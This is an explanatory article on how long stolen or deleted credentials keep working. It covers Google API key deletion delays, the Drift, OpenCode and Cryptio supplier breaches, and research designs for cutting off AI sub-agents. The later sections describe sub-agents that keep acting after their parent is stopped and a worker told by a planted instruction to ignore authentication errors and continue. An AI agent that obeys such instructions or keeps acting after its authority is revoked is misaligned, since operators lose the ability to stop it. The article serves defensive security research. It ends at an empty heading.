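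If Google kept to its September plan, a deleted standard key can no longer reach Gemini. At four attempts a second, the one-minute delay that Aikido measured for the newer keys would allow 240 attempts, compared with 5,520 over 23 minutes. Standard keys for other services, such as Maps and the BigQuery database, showed the same long delay in Aikido's tests, and the Gemini change does not affect them. In *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google's own Python software rejected the new keys and asks for the old type back. Google replied that AI Studio, its website for Gemini developers, will issue only the new ones.

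### How other issuers compare

Few issuers' revocation delays have public measurements, and a company's promise is much weaker evidence than a test. The table keeps the two apart.

| Credential | Time until it stops working | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google standard API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Ten trials by Aikido |
| Google's newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Aikido's test |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Aikido's test |
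| Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key | About 4 seconds | Research by Eduard Agavriloae, as Leon reports it |
| LTX API key | "Immediately" | The company's help page |
| Apollo GraphOS API key | "Right away" | The company's announcement |

The last two entries come from LTX's *Delete or revoke an API key* and Apollo's *API Key Management now in GraphOS Studio* (Charleston, 2026). Both companies' claims may be accurate, but Google made much the same promise in its dialog, and its keys kept working after deletion. Apollo's interface improves on Google's in one respect, because a revoked key stays in the owner's list, where investigators can examine it.

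Agavriloae showed that a deleted AWS key could create new credentials during the four seconds it kept working. Mreža's *Googlevi API ključevi ostaju aktivni i do pola sata nakon brisanja* dates the finding to December 2025. A person could hardly react that fast, but a program that keeps checking the key's status might, and any credential it created would outlive the deleted key. A standard Google key carries no identity with permissions, so a thief probably cannot create credentials with it. Amazon's four seconds may therefore be more dangerous than Google's 23 minutes, depending on what the stolen key can do. Google service account keys carry a similar risk, because an access token obtained with one may outlast the key.

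*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within 60 seconds of its discovery. Google's standard keys take 8 to 23 times that long to stop working after deletion. For the newer Gemini keys, propagating the deletion takes nearly the whole minute, which would leave almost no time to report the leak and decide what to do. However, because the standard accepts keys that are still "dying", an issuer could claim to meet it by starting a slow deletion within the minute.

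Fast propagation also doesn't help until someone cancels the key. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 768 keys gave full control of their accounts and that 526 of them were root keys, which have the highest level of access. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) found 543,699 working credentials of all kinds in a snapshot of public code. Half had been public for more than 784 days. Like GitGuardian's count of old keys, the figure leaves out credentials that owners cancelled promptly. For those it does count, another 23 minutes would add very little to the time they were exposed.

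### What an owner can do before the key is dead

Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect, which is somewhat longer than the longest delay he saw. In the meantime, the owner can turn off the service the thief wants, such as the Gemini API, for the whole project, or turn off billing, which stops all the project's paid services. Either step can also stop the owner's own products. Aikido did not measure how long either takes to work, so the owner should check that it has. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) notes a similar tradeoff with service accounts, where disabling one can stop access immediately but interrupts every program that uses it.

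Restrictions on a key work best if the owner sets them before a theft. By default, a standard key works from anywhere and with every compatible service the project has enabled, but the owner can limit it to particular services and network addresses. Daily Security Review's *Deleted Google API Keys Stay Active for Up to 23 Minutes* (2026) points out that an existing address restriction would block an outside thief even during the delay after deletion. A restriction added after the theft may take as long as a deletion to reach Google's servers. Limiting a key to certain websites gives less protection, since a thief's program can falsely name one of those sites as the source of its requests.

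If the key belongs to a service account, the owner can remove that account's permissions. The owner can also delete sensitive files from Gemini so that a thief has less to take. A spending cap limits the bill but not the loss of data.

Google's console shows requests by credential, so the owner can watch for requests that still succeed after a key is deleted. These may come from a thief or a forgotten script. Rejected requests are harder to interpret because the console groups them across all of a project's deleted keys as "apikey:UNKNOWN". It therefore doesn't distinguish a thief trying a key deleted today from an old program still trying one deleted months ago.

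The owner can also test the key directly, having saved a copy before deleting it. One rejection proves little. If a share *p* of requests would still succeed, and each request reaches a server at random, the chance that *n* requests in a row all fail is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If 5% of requests still succeed, the owner needs 59 straight failures to bring the chance of missing this below 5%, which takes about 15 seconds at four requests a second. If 1% still succeed, it takes 299 failures and about 75 seconds. Real requests do not reach servers at random, as Aikido's regional results show, so the owner should test from several regions and keep going for several minutes. These tests can give the owner reasonable confidence that the key no longer works, but only Google could confirm it.

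Google Cloud lets customers restore a key within 30 days of deleting it, which helps when someone deletes the wrong one. But a colleague who restores a stolen key to fix a broken script also restores the thief's access.

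## Customer keys held by third parties: Drift, OpenCode and Cryptio

An owner who knows that a Google key has been stolen can delete it, although the deletion takes effect slowly. A theft is harder to discover when the key is stolen from a supplier. Companies routinely give outside software credentials for their other accounts so that, for example, a chat agent can save a sales lead in a customer database. If someone breaks into the supplier, nothing unusual happens on the company's own machines, and the company may depend on others to tell it about the breach. Breaches at Drift, OpenCode and Cryptio each exposed the credentials of many customers.

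### One chat agent and hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, says more than 5,000 customers use its products. Drift sends promising visitors' details to Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records and support requests. To do this, Drift stored OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Customers could also connect Drift to email, file storage and AI models.

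In August 2025, a thief used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from many of these Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Most of the dates come from three sources: a report by Google's threat intelligence group, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025); the notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*; and a log by Cloudflare (2025), an affected customer, of the thief's actions in its Salesforce account. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) and Krebs on Security (2025) date some of the later steps.

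| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | The thief enters Salesloft's GitHub account, and later takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems | Clari/Salesloft |
| 8 August | First known use of the tokens against Salesforce accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | The thief reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 12 August | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account | Cloudflare |
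| 17 August | The thief copies Cloudflare's support cases | Cloudflare |
| 18 August | Last known use against Salesforce accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens | Larsen and colleagues |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce tell Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 27 August | Salesloft says the theft could affect every Drift integration | Sophos |
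| 28 August | Google revokes the email tokens | Larsen and colleagues |
| 28 August | Salesforce blocks Drift | Krebs on Security |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its own customers | Cloudflare |
| 5 to 16 September | Salesloft keeps Drift offline | Clari/Salesloft |

Salesloft says it detected the problem on 20 August and cut the Salesforce connections the same day. That was 12 days after the first known use of the tokens and about five months after the thief's first activity in March. By then the thief had copied Cloudflare's support cases and deleted the record of the export job. The copying took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, too little time for any customer to react. The chance to stop it came during the four and a half days before, when the thief logged in repeatedly, counted records and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow.

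Okta, which sells login management software, points out that the activity looked legitimate because the tokens were valid and Drift was supposed to make automated requests. But Salesloft later explained that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published set of network addresses, whereas the thief used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Cloudflare could have found this mismatch in its own logs if it had known to look. Salesforce was probably better placed to notice it, because it could see logins to many customers' accounts at once, and both of the addresses in Cloudflare's log also appear in Google's general list for the campaign. A rule accepting Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked these logins even if nobody had noticed them.

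### How a refresh token outlives the access tokens it creates

When a customer connects Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token, and Drift uses the refresh token to renew the access token without involving an administrator. This lets a chat agent save a lead at any hour, even months after the person who set it up has left the company. A thief with a copy of the refresh token can renew access in the same way.

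Suppose access tokens for Cloudflare's account lasted two hours. A token issued when the thief first logged in, at 22:14 on 12 August, would have expired soon after midnight. The thief came back on 13, 14, 16 and 17 August. A thief with only the access token would have been locked out long before copying the support cases, but one who also had the refresh token could get a new access token with one extra request at each return. Larsen and colleagues do not say which kind of token the thief used at each login, but Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds.

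An app normally has to prove its identity with a client secret when it redeems a refresh token. This protects against someone who has only the token, but helps less against an intruder in the app's systems, who may take both. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that the Drift intruder had copied secrets from the settings of running programs, though its published summary does not list those secrets.

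Okta blames the tokens' long lifetimes. Many were months old, and Okta argues that credentials should expire when the work they were issued for ends. This would have protected companies that had stopped using Drift but forgotten to disconnect it. For companies still using Drift, the work had not ended, and a system that automatically renewed Drift's access could have renewed the thief's too. Okta also recommends DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a private key held by the app. A copied token is useless without that key, so the protection depends on storing the key where an intruder in the app's cloud account cannot copy it.

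### Why the platform could act before its customers

Salesforce had issued every Drift token for Salesforce accounts and could identify them all by the app they belonged to, so it could cancel them together without knowing which ones the thief had used. Salesloft replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which it says invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens.

A customer first had to find out that it had a connection to cancel. Salesloft published a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare says it had no indication then that Salesloft's action concerned it. Krebs on Security notes that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. Salesloft wrote of "a security issue", said it had cut the connections "out of an abundance of caution", and asked administrators to reconnect. An administrator could easily have taken this for routine maintenance. Workday, which sells personnel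 and finance software, also learned of the problem on 23 August. It had to cancel Drift's tokens and check which of its own suppliers used Drift.

The central revocation also missed some tokens. In its first notice, Salesloft said the issue did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Eight days later, Google found that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. It reports that the thief accessed only a very small number of accounts that day, so the narrow first response may have done little harm, but the thief had held the tokens for at least 19 days by the time Google revoked them.

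API keys were harder to revoke. Some customers had created a key at another service and pasted it into Drift, and neither Salesloft nor Salesforce could revoke a key that someone else had issued. Salesloft told these customers to look up their connections in Drift's settings, then revoke each key at the service that issued it. It was still giving this advice when it took Drift offline on 5 September, which presumably left customers who hadn't yet looked up their connections unable to do so. A supplier shutting down after a breach should first send each customer a list of the credentials it held.

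Customers who followed the first notice and reconnected Drift on 20 August gave new tokens to a product that nobody had yet confirmed was secure. Mandiant later put the end of the intrusion at 5 September. In its notices, Salesloft did not mention any theft of replacement tokens, and in August it said it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity. But it had not yet established how the attacker got in, so the new tokens may have been no safer than the old ones.

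### Secrets inside the stolen data

Revoking Drift's tokens cut off the thief's access to the Salesforce accounts but did not invalidate the credentials in the records already copied. Support requests often contain credentials because customers may paste in a log or a key. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the thief mainly wanted these secrets, and describe searches of the stolen data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. These secrets came from different issuers, who had no reason to cancel them when Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens.

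Cloudflare therefore had to search its own copy of everything the thief had taken. It wrote scanning tools that looked for the known formats of its tokens and for strings random enough to be secrets. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced each one as soon as it found it, between 26 and 29 August. By then the thief had held the text for at least nine days. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the tokens, which suggests that the thief had not yet tried them or had little interest in them.

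As the issuer, Cloudflare could cancel its own tokens without waiting for their owners. It could not cancel an Amazon key or a database password shared in the same support case, so on 2 September it told customers to replace anything they had shared. The video company Brightcove added a similar warning to its notice two days later. News of the exposed secrets had to pass from Salesloft to its customers and then to those customers' customers, each of whom might have to contact another issuer. Every step added days to the exposure window, while a thief with a scanner could find the secrets without waiting for any of these notices.

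On 9 August, three days before the thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, someone at the same network address used TruffleHog, a free tool for finding and checking secrets, to test a customer's Cloudflare token. The test failed because the token was no longer valid. Cloudflare thinks the token may have come from another Drift customer. If so, the thief was already testing secrets from the first victims while still stealing from others.

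### OpenCode and the model keys it stored for teams

OpenCode is an open-source AI agent for programmers. Its Console service lets a team share access to commercial AI models without giving every member the team's API keys. An administrator saves the keys in Console, which uses them to send the team's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Fewer people can leak the keys this way, but one break-in at Console can expose the keys of many teams.

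On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder broke into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenCode confirmed the breach the next day, emailed the affected customers and notified the three model providers. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had saved outside providers' keys, and linked it to a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It requires a great many answers, so a thief has a reason to run up charges as fast as the keys allow.

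OpenCode warned users much sooner than Salesloft did, but users woke up to find they had already been charged. 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026) reports that one user lost $400 from an Anthropic account and another lost more than $1,700. These figures come from users' own posts. The article also describes accounts that topped up automatically when the balance ran out. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) reports that the theft of another user's quota triggered Google Cloud's fraud controls, which stopped the user's entire production account even though the theft involved only model calls.

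The model providers could see the sudden spending and cancel the keys on their own servers. OpenCode could delete its stored copies, but that would not have affected the thief's. By the morning of 18 October, Beijing time, Lydia Hallie of Anthropic had announced that the company had revoked every Claude key it suspected had leaked. This protected owners who had not yet read OpenCode's email from further charges on those keys, but it also stopped any of their programs that relied on one.

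Safeguard, a software security company, advised affected teams to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, which leaves the thief's copy working in the meantime. At $1,700 a day, a thief spends about $71 an hour. A team that needs two hours to install a new key would pay roughly $140 to avoid an outage, which many businesses would accept. A team that needs a week would pay nearly $12,000, and should probably revoke first or immediately set a low spending limit. Here too, a customer may have to find out which keys it shared before it can revoke them. Safeguard told teams to list every key that anyone had ever saved in Console, including those added by other administrators.

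### Cryptio and the exchanges

Cryptio sells accounting software to companies that hold cryptocurrency. The software reads customers' balances and transactions from exchanges and from the custodians that store their assets, using an API key that the customer supplies for each account. Coin Insider's *Cryptio Urges Customers to Revoke Exchange API Keys After Security Breach* reports that an intruder gained access to Cryptio's platform and tried to transfer assets with some of these keys. In an update of 26 November 2026, Cryptio said that every attempt it knew of had failed and that it had found no losses. A spokesperson said the intruder had used advanced AI tools but did not explain how.

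Cryptio took its platform offline and told customers to revoke every key they had shared with it, directly with the companies that had issued them, including Binance, Coinbase and Kraken. Cryptio had more than 400 business customers in March. If each had, hypothetically, accounts with three exchanges or custodians, customers would have had to revoke over 1,200 keys, many of them handled by finance staff who had last seen the key when they created it. Cryptio also worked with the exchanges and custodians to revoke affected keys. It has not confirmed that every exposed connection is closed.

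Cryptio normally asks for read-only keys, which can show an account's balance but not move money out of it. This may explain why the transfers failed, or some of the keys may already have been invalid. The company has not given a reason. Like a quota, read-only permission limits the damage even if the owner never reads the warning. It doesn't protect the account information, and a list of which companies hold the most cryptocurrency is valuable to a thief.

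Unlike Salesloft in its first notice, Cryptio told customers not to reconnect until it had confirmed that this was safe. It also warned that it would never ask for keys or wallet details. Fraudsters can exploit this kind of breach because customers expect an urgent message about their keys and may give the keys to an impostor.

### Who held each secret and who could cancel it

| Stolen secret | Who held it for the customer | Who was best placed to detect abuse | Who could revoke it | Who suffered if nobody did |
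|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft | Salesforce, which saw logins across customers | Salesforce, Salesloft or the customer | Drift's customers and the people in their records |
| API keys pasted into Drift | Salesloft | The service that issued the key | That service or the customer | Drift's customers |
| Secrets pasted into support cases | The company giving support, in its Salesforce account | The service that issued the secret | That service or the secret's owner | The owner who had asked for support |
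| Model keys saved in OpenCode Console | OpenCode | The model provider, or the owner from the bill | The model provider or the owner | The owner, through charges and halted accounts |
| Exchange keys given to Cryptio | Cryptio | The exchange or custodian | The exchange, custodian or customer | Cryptio's customers |

In every row, the issuer could see abuse and stop it, but usually could not tell that a supplier had lost the secret. The supplier knew of the break-in but could not revoke the stolen credentials, except for Drift's OAuth tokens. The customer could revoke them and had the most to lose, but was generally the last to learn of the break-in.

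### Whether issuers should revoke on a supplier's warning

Issuers could avoid the slowest step, waiting for the customer, by revoking a credential as soon as a supplier reports it stolen. Salesforce and Salesloft did this on 20 August. If they had waited for customers to agree, Cloudflare's token would have stayed valid for at least three more days. The revocation caused little disruption. An administrator had to disconnect Drift, reconnect it and log in, and until then the chat agent could not save leads to Salesforce.

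The larger outages came later, when Salesforce cut off whole products. At the end of August it also disconnected Salesloft's main sales software as a precaution, although Salesloft said there was no sign of malicious activity in it. Sales teams could no longer import records from Salesforce or log their work there, and their forecasts went stale or disappeared. The connection stayed down until at least 6 September. These disruptions are a reason to keep a response narrow, but not much of a reason to avoid revoking stolen tokens, which took a few minutes to replace.

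API keys pose a more serious problem because, as with keys leaked on GitHub, the issuer usually can't tell which of the owner's products depend on them. A rough test compares two costs:

*revoke at once if: chance of abuse while waiting × loss from that abuse > cost of an unprepared outage*

Suppose a key's owner needs three days to respond and a thief would spend $1,700 a day, for a possible loss of $5,100. If a sudden outage would cost the owner $2,000, immediate revocation is worthwhile when the chance of abuse exceeds 39%. In the OpenCode breach, the chance probably exceeded this, because thieves were already spending on other customers' keys. If the outage would cost $50,000, the $5,100 loss would not justify immediate revocation even if abuse were certain, and the provider should instead limit the key's spending and telephone the owner. The calculation also changes if the key gives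 access to private files, because the loss may have no obvious limit.

Another objection is that a competitor could falsely report a company's keys as stolen to knock its products offline. The provider can largely prevent this by requiring the supplier to submit the actual keys, which only someone who holds them can do. A malicious supplier could already do worse with a working key than get it cancelled. OAuth's revocation standard similarly lets an app ask the issuer to cancel a token the app holds. Few API keys have an equivalent, although several groups are developing standards for sending revocations between organizations.

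A supplier's honest warning can still be wrong about how far a theft extends, as Salesloft's first notice was. Issuers would do better to assume that a thief who reached a supplier's stored credentials took all of them. They would then have to act on more keys, and the number of unnecessary outages would depend mostly on how customers had set those keys up. Safeguard advises teams that keep using OpenCode Console to give it a separate, restricted key. Revoking a key that only the supplier uses interrupts only the supplier's service, which the customer would want to suspend anyway, so the issuer can revoke it as soon as the warning arrives. If a key also runs other products, the issuer should restrict its use immediately and give the owner a few hours to replace it, unless someone is already abusing it.

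## Proposals for withdrawing an agent's delegated authority

Salesforce could revoke all of Drift's tokens at once because it had issued them. But an AI agent may start dozens of sub-agents on different services and give each a credential derived from its own, so that no single issuer can see all the credentials. If the operator then shuts down the first agent, the sub-agents keep working because their credentials are still valid.

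Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, uses the term "zombie agents" for sub-agents that keep working after their parent agent is stopped. In one example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software, each with permission to change and deploy code. Halfway through, the coding agent begins writing patches with security flaws, and the operator stops it. The sub-agents keep deploying flawed code until their tokens expire, up to an hour later. This example involves no theft, but the same problem could remain after an operator stops a coding agent that an attacker has taken over.

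### Where the existing standards stop

A request under OAuth's revocation standard, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, can cancel a token and others from the same grant, but no others. A sub-agent keeps its access if its token came from another issuer or a separate grant. The operator has to find each of those tokens and ask its issuer to cancel it.

Global Token Revocation, a draft standard, would let another system, such as a company's login service, ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, note that the draft distinguishes accepting such a request from completing it, and lets the issuer send a notice on completion. But the request counts as complete once the issuer has finished its own work, without confirmation from the systems that accept the tokens, some of which may have cached an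 earlier approval.

The OpenID Foundation's shared-signals specifications define how an issuer notifies other organizations of a revocation. The issuer can push a notice to each recipient, or recipients can poll for new ones. In both cases, the issuer learns only that the recipient acknowledged the notice, so it still has a record of a successful delivery if the recipient then fails to pass the notice on to its own servers. A later poll may not recover the notice. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a notice that a recipient had acknowledged after a push was no longer pending, so a later poll would not have returned it.

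GitHub's emergency controls used to cut off all of a user's credentials at once. In August 2026, GitHub announced in *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* that administrators could instead cut off one type, such as personal access tokens, SSH keys or the tokens that apps use on someone's behalf. Administrators can withdraw a credential's approval to use the company's single sign-on, or delete the credential. An administrator who suspects a coding agent can delete an employee's personal access tokens without breaking tools that use the employee's SSH keys. GitHub logs each action and emails the affected users.

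Sorting credentials by type helps in an emergency, but the types don't match the chain of delegation. If an employee gave personal access tokens to two agents and one misbehaved, deleting all tokens of that type would stop both agents from using them but leave in place any SSH key the misbehaving agent had added. GitHub's announcement gives no figure for how quickly a revocation takes effect.

### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

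Deochake's design lets an operator cut off sub-agents without having to find them. A sub-agent's credential works only alongside a recent heartbeat, which is a signed message from the agent that created the sub-agent (its parent). When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the sub-agents lose access once their last heartbeat is too old.

The parent has one key to prove its identity and another that it uses only to sign heartbeats. It derives a new key for each sub-agent and issues a credential tied to its own heartbeat key, so a heartbeat from a different parent won't work. Time is divided into fixed intervals of, say, ten seconds. In each interval the parent signs the interval's number and sends the result to its sub-agents. A sub-agent then uses a service in three steps:

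1. The service sends the sub-agent a random challenge.
2. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat, and returns them with its credential.
3. The service checks the heartbeat's age, the parent's signature, the link between parent and credential, and the sub-agent's signature.

The service needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so it can make these checks while cut off from the issuer. The random challenge prevents a thief from replaying an earlier answer.

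The time for which a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops has a fixed limit:

*window ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error*

Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and services accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old. The parent signs one at 12:00:00, and the operator stops it a moment later. Services round age down to whole 10-second intervals, so this heartbeat counts as 30 seconds old until 12:00:40, and services keep accepting it for 40 seconds after the stop. If the operator had stopped the parent at 12:00:09, this window would have been 31 seconds. A service whose clock is one second slow adds another second, for a maximum of 41.

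Clock errors can matter much more than this. In Deochake's test, a service with a clock 30 seconds slow kept accepting sub-agents for 70 seconds. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older than they are, so legitimate agents may lose access.

Shorter settings reduce the window. With heartbeats every 2 seconds and a maximum age of 6 seconds, the window is at most 8 seconds, and Deochake measured 7.8. But the parent must send five times as many heartbeats, and an interruption of a few seconds can stop every sub-agent.

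Deochake suggests letting the underlying OAuth token last much longer, for example 24 hours, because the heartbeat serves the same purpose as expiry. Every service then needs to check the heartbeat. A service that runs only the usual token checks would accept a stopped agent's sub-agents for up to a day, compared with up to an hour under the tokens the design is meant to replace.

### What a thief could still do

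A thief who copies a sub-agent's key and its latest heartbeat can use them only briefly, unless the thief keeps receiving new heartbeats. In Deochake's theft test, the real sub-agent and the impostor both had access while the parent was running, and both lost it 13.2 seconds after the operator revoked the parent. Stealing the parent's heartbeat key is far more serious because the thief can then sign new heartbeats indefinitely. Someone has to tell every service to stop trusting that key, which requires a network connection that the design otherwise doesn't need. Deochake assumes that the parent keeps the key in secure hardware that prevents copying.

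The operator can also try to cut off a single sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats, but this may not work. In the published algorithm, all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so an excluded sub-agent could apparently copy it from a sibling and keep operating. The risk seems greatest in the version where sub-agents forward heartbeats to one another.

### Tests on a swarm of agents

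Deochake tested the design with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Five workers made tool calls continuously until Deochake killed the agent directing them. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The settings allowed calls to continue for up to 20 seconds.

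Both groups made about four calls a second. At that pace, a one-hour token would allow about 14,000 calls after the shutdown, compared with about 160 in the 40-second window that Deochake recommends. The "zero post-revocation tool calls" in the paper's abstract counts only calls made after the window has closed.

In another test, a worker received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. Safety rules inside the agent's own software failed to stop it, and it made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the worker made ten attempts and the service rejected them all. Heartbeats have an advantage over asking an agent to stop because the result doesn't depend on whether the agent obeys.

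Deochake also built a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents and killed the one at the top. The other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, inside the 20-second limit. In a smaller test, a sub-agent's own sub-agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. Deochake lists this result as a pass without explaining the overrun, which may only reflect how often the program checked. The heartbeat checks added 0.71% to the time agents needed for five software tasks.

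Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is the 3,600-second life of a one-hour access token divided by 40 seconds. The comparison assumes that services never check whether the token is still valid. Against five-minute certificates, another of Deochake's baselines, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. Live checks with the issuer are faster than heartbeats, and the Sovereign Execution Broker's five-second checks were also faster in its own test. Heartbeats are most useful where services often lose contact with the issuer but sub-agents can still reach their parent.

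### When heartbeats fail by accident

When heartbeats stop, a service refuses the sub-agent because it can't distinguish the operator shutting down the parent from a crash or a network failure. With the recommended settings, a 40-second network failure stops a whole swarm of legitimate agents, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. The swarm might be halfway through moving a customer database, for example.

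Occasional lost messages do much less harm, because a sub-agent can miss several heartbeats in a row before it loses access. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals. Services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when the network lost 10% of heartbeats at random, and 1.24% when it lost 30%. At 10% loss, cutting the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 1.11%. Sending each heartbeat over two separate paths reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01%. These figures assume that each loss is independent, whereas a broken connection loses every heartbeat until someone repairs it.

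The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance and give them to its sub-agents as a reserve. In the simulation, a reserve of three reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% at 10% loss. Deochake says this doesn't weaken safety, but the sub-agents can still use the reserve after the parent stops. With the recommended settings, three extra heartbeats would lengthen the window from 40 seconds to 70, unless the operator can reach the services and tell them to reject the parent's key.

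### Withdrawing one link in a chain of delegation

Stopping a parent agent's heartbeats cuts off everything that depends on them, which may be too broad if a sub-agent also works for someone else. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes revoking a single link between two agents and working out exactly which agents lose authority as a result.

Suppose a company authorizes a scheduling agent, A, and a billing agent, B. Both authorize a shared calendar agent, C, which authorizes a messaging agent, D. There are two chains of authority from the company to D:

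*company → A → C → D*

*company → B → C → D*

If the company withdraws A's link to C, C can still work for B, and D can still work for C. VERA finds the affected agents by comparing the graph before and after the change:

*agents that lose authority = agents the company could reach before − agents it can still reach*

The table compares this with a simpler method, called a tree cascade, that cancels every agent below the withdrawn link.

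| Link withdrawn | Agents that lose authority under VERA | Agents that a tree cascade cancels |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | None | C and D |
| B to C | None | C and D |
| A to C and B to C together | C and D | C and D |
| C to D | D | D |
| Company to A | A | A, C and D |

A program that withdraws several links at once needs to work out their combined effect. Suppose C has authority only through links from A and B, and both are withdrawn. A program that checks each withdrawal separately revokes nobody, because C would keep its authority if it lost only one link. In almost 40,000 trials on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. An operator cleaning up after a break-in is likely to withdraw many links together, so this mistake could leave an intruder with access.

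A revocation can also fail to reach agents at another company. Suppose only A has authorized C, and D belongs to another company. Withdrawing A's link to C should stop D as well, but the first company may be able to cancel only the credentials in its own registry. To avoid this, each company signs the links that its agents create, and the receiving agent's company signs a list of the links it has accepted. Any service with these records can determine which agents have lost authority without asking a central registry. The signed lists also prevent someone from hiding B's link to make C appear unauthorized. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the check took just under half a second, and a service needs to run it only when a revocation arrives.

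The researchers tested VERA on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. These included 320 cases in which a shared agent lost one link but still had another. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, while the tree cascade cancelled it in all 320. Revocation limited to one company left some agents active in all 880 cases where the effects should have crossed a company boundary. The 500 runs were 20 repetitions of each of 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers had chosen, so they show that the methods differ as the theory predicts, but not how often real companies would have the problem.

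VERA gives the right answer only if either parent's permission is enough by itself. If a payment needs approval from both A and B, losing one link should stop it. The reason for the revocation matters too. If someone has taken over C, the operator should revoke C entirely so that it can't keep working for B. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers a related case in which someone takes over A while the credentials of the agents below it remain valid. The proposed design checks the security of the whole chain each time an agent acts, and can restrict the affected branch without cancelling its credentials. It can also send a warning upward, for example if D reads a malicious file that might affect C's work. The design relies on another system to detect the problem, and the paper supports it with worked examples, not measurements.

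### When a revocation is complete

VERA determines who should lose access but leaves delivery of the revocation to other systems. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* examines what happens during delivery. Its subject is gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools and decide which calls to allow. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

- C0: The issuer records the revocation.
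- C1: The sender puts a signed notice in its queue.
- C2: The recipient acknowledges the notice.
- C3: The recipient verifies and stores it.
- C4: Every gateway starts blocking the agent and confirms this.
- C5: No blocked action takes effect through any gateway during a set period.

Under one proposal, a revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every listed gateway has confirmed the block, and separate records from the tools show no forbidden effects. Reaching stage C3 is not enough, because two systems can have identical records up to that stage while one blocks every call and the other still has a gateway that never received the revocation.

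To test this, the researchers set up 16 cloud servers, including eight gateways, with Keycloak, an open-source login server, as the issuer. Keycloak sent each revocation to two recipients, each responsible for four gateways. In normal operation, the gateways refused all 225 test calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between one recipient and its gateways. The recipient still acknowledged and stored every notice, but its four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call created a file or a database entry. This happened in all 30 repetitions, and again in all 30 on a separately built set of servers. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

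The failure rate was almost 50% because the researchers cut off half of the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen in practice. The experiment does show that a dashboard could report a successful delivery while agents continue to change files.

The researchers also tested a live agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks, revoking its authority after its first tool call. When the block reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, all of which failed. When the recipient stored the notice but the gateways never got it, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 changes followed. These totals don't directly measure the extra harm, because an agent may give up sooner when its calls are refused. The agent also completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs, so much of this activity achieved little.

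The researchers built a monitor that applies their test and classifies a revocation as complete, partly enforced, violated, or impossible to judge from the evidence. If a forbidden action takes effect, the revocation still counts as violated even if the gateway later sends its confirmation. Across eight test cases, treating C3 as completion gave seven false reports of success, and treating C4 as completion gave five. The monitor gave none, though the researchers had written the cases and the correct answers themselves. Recording confirmations from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds.

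### Work that is already in a queue

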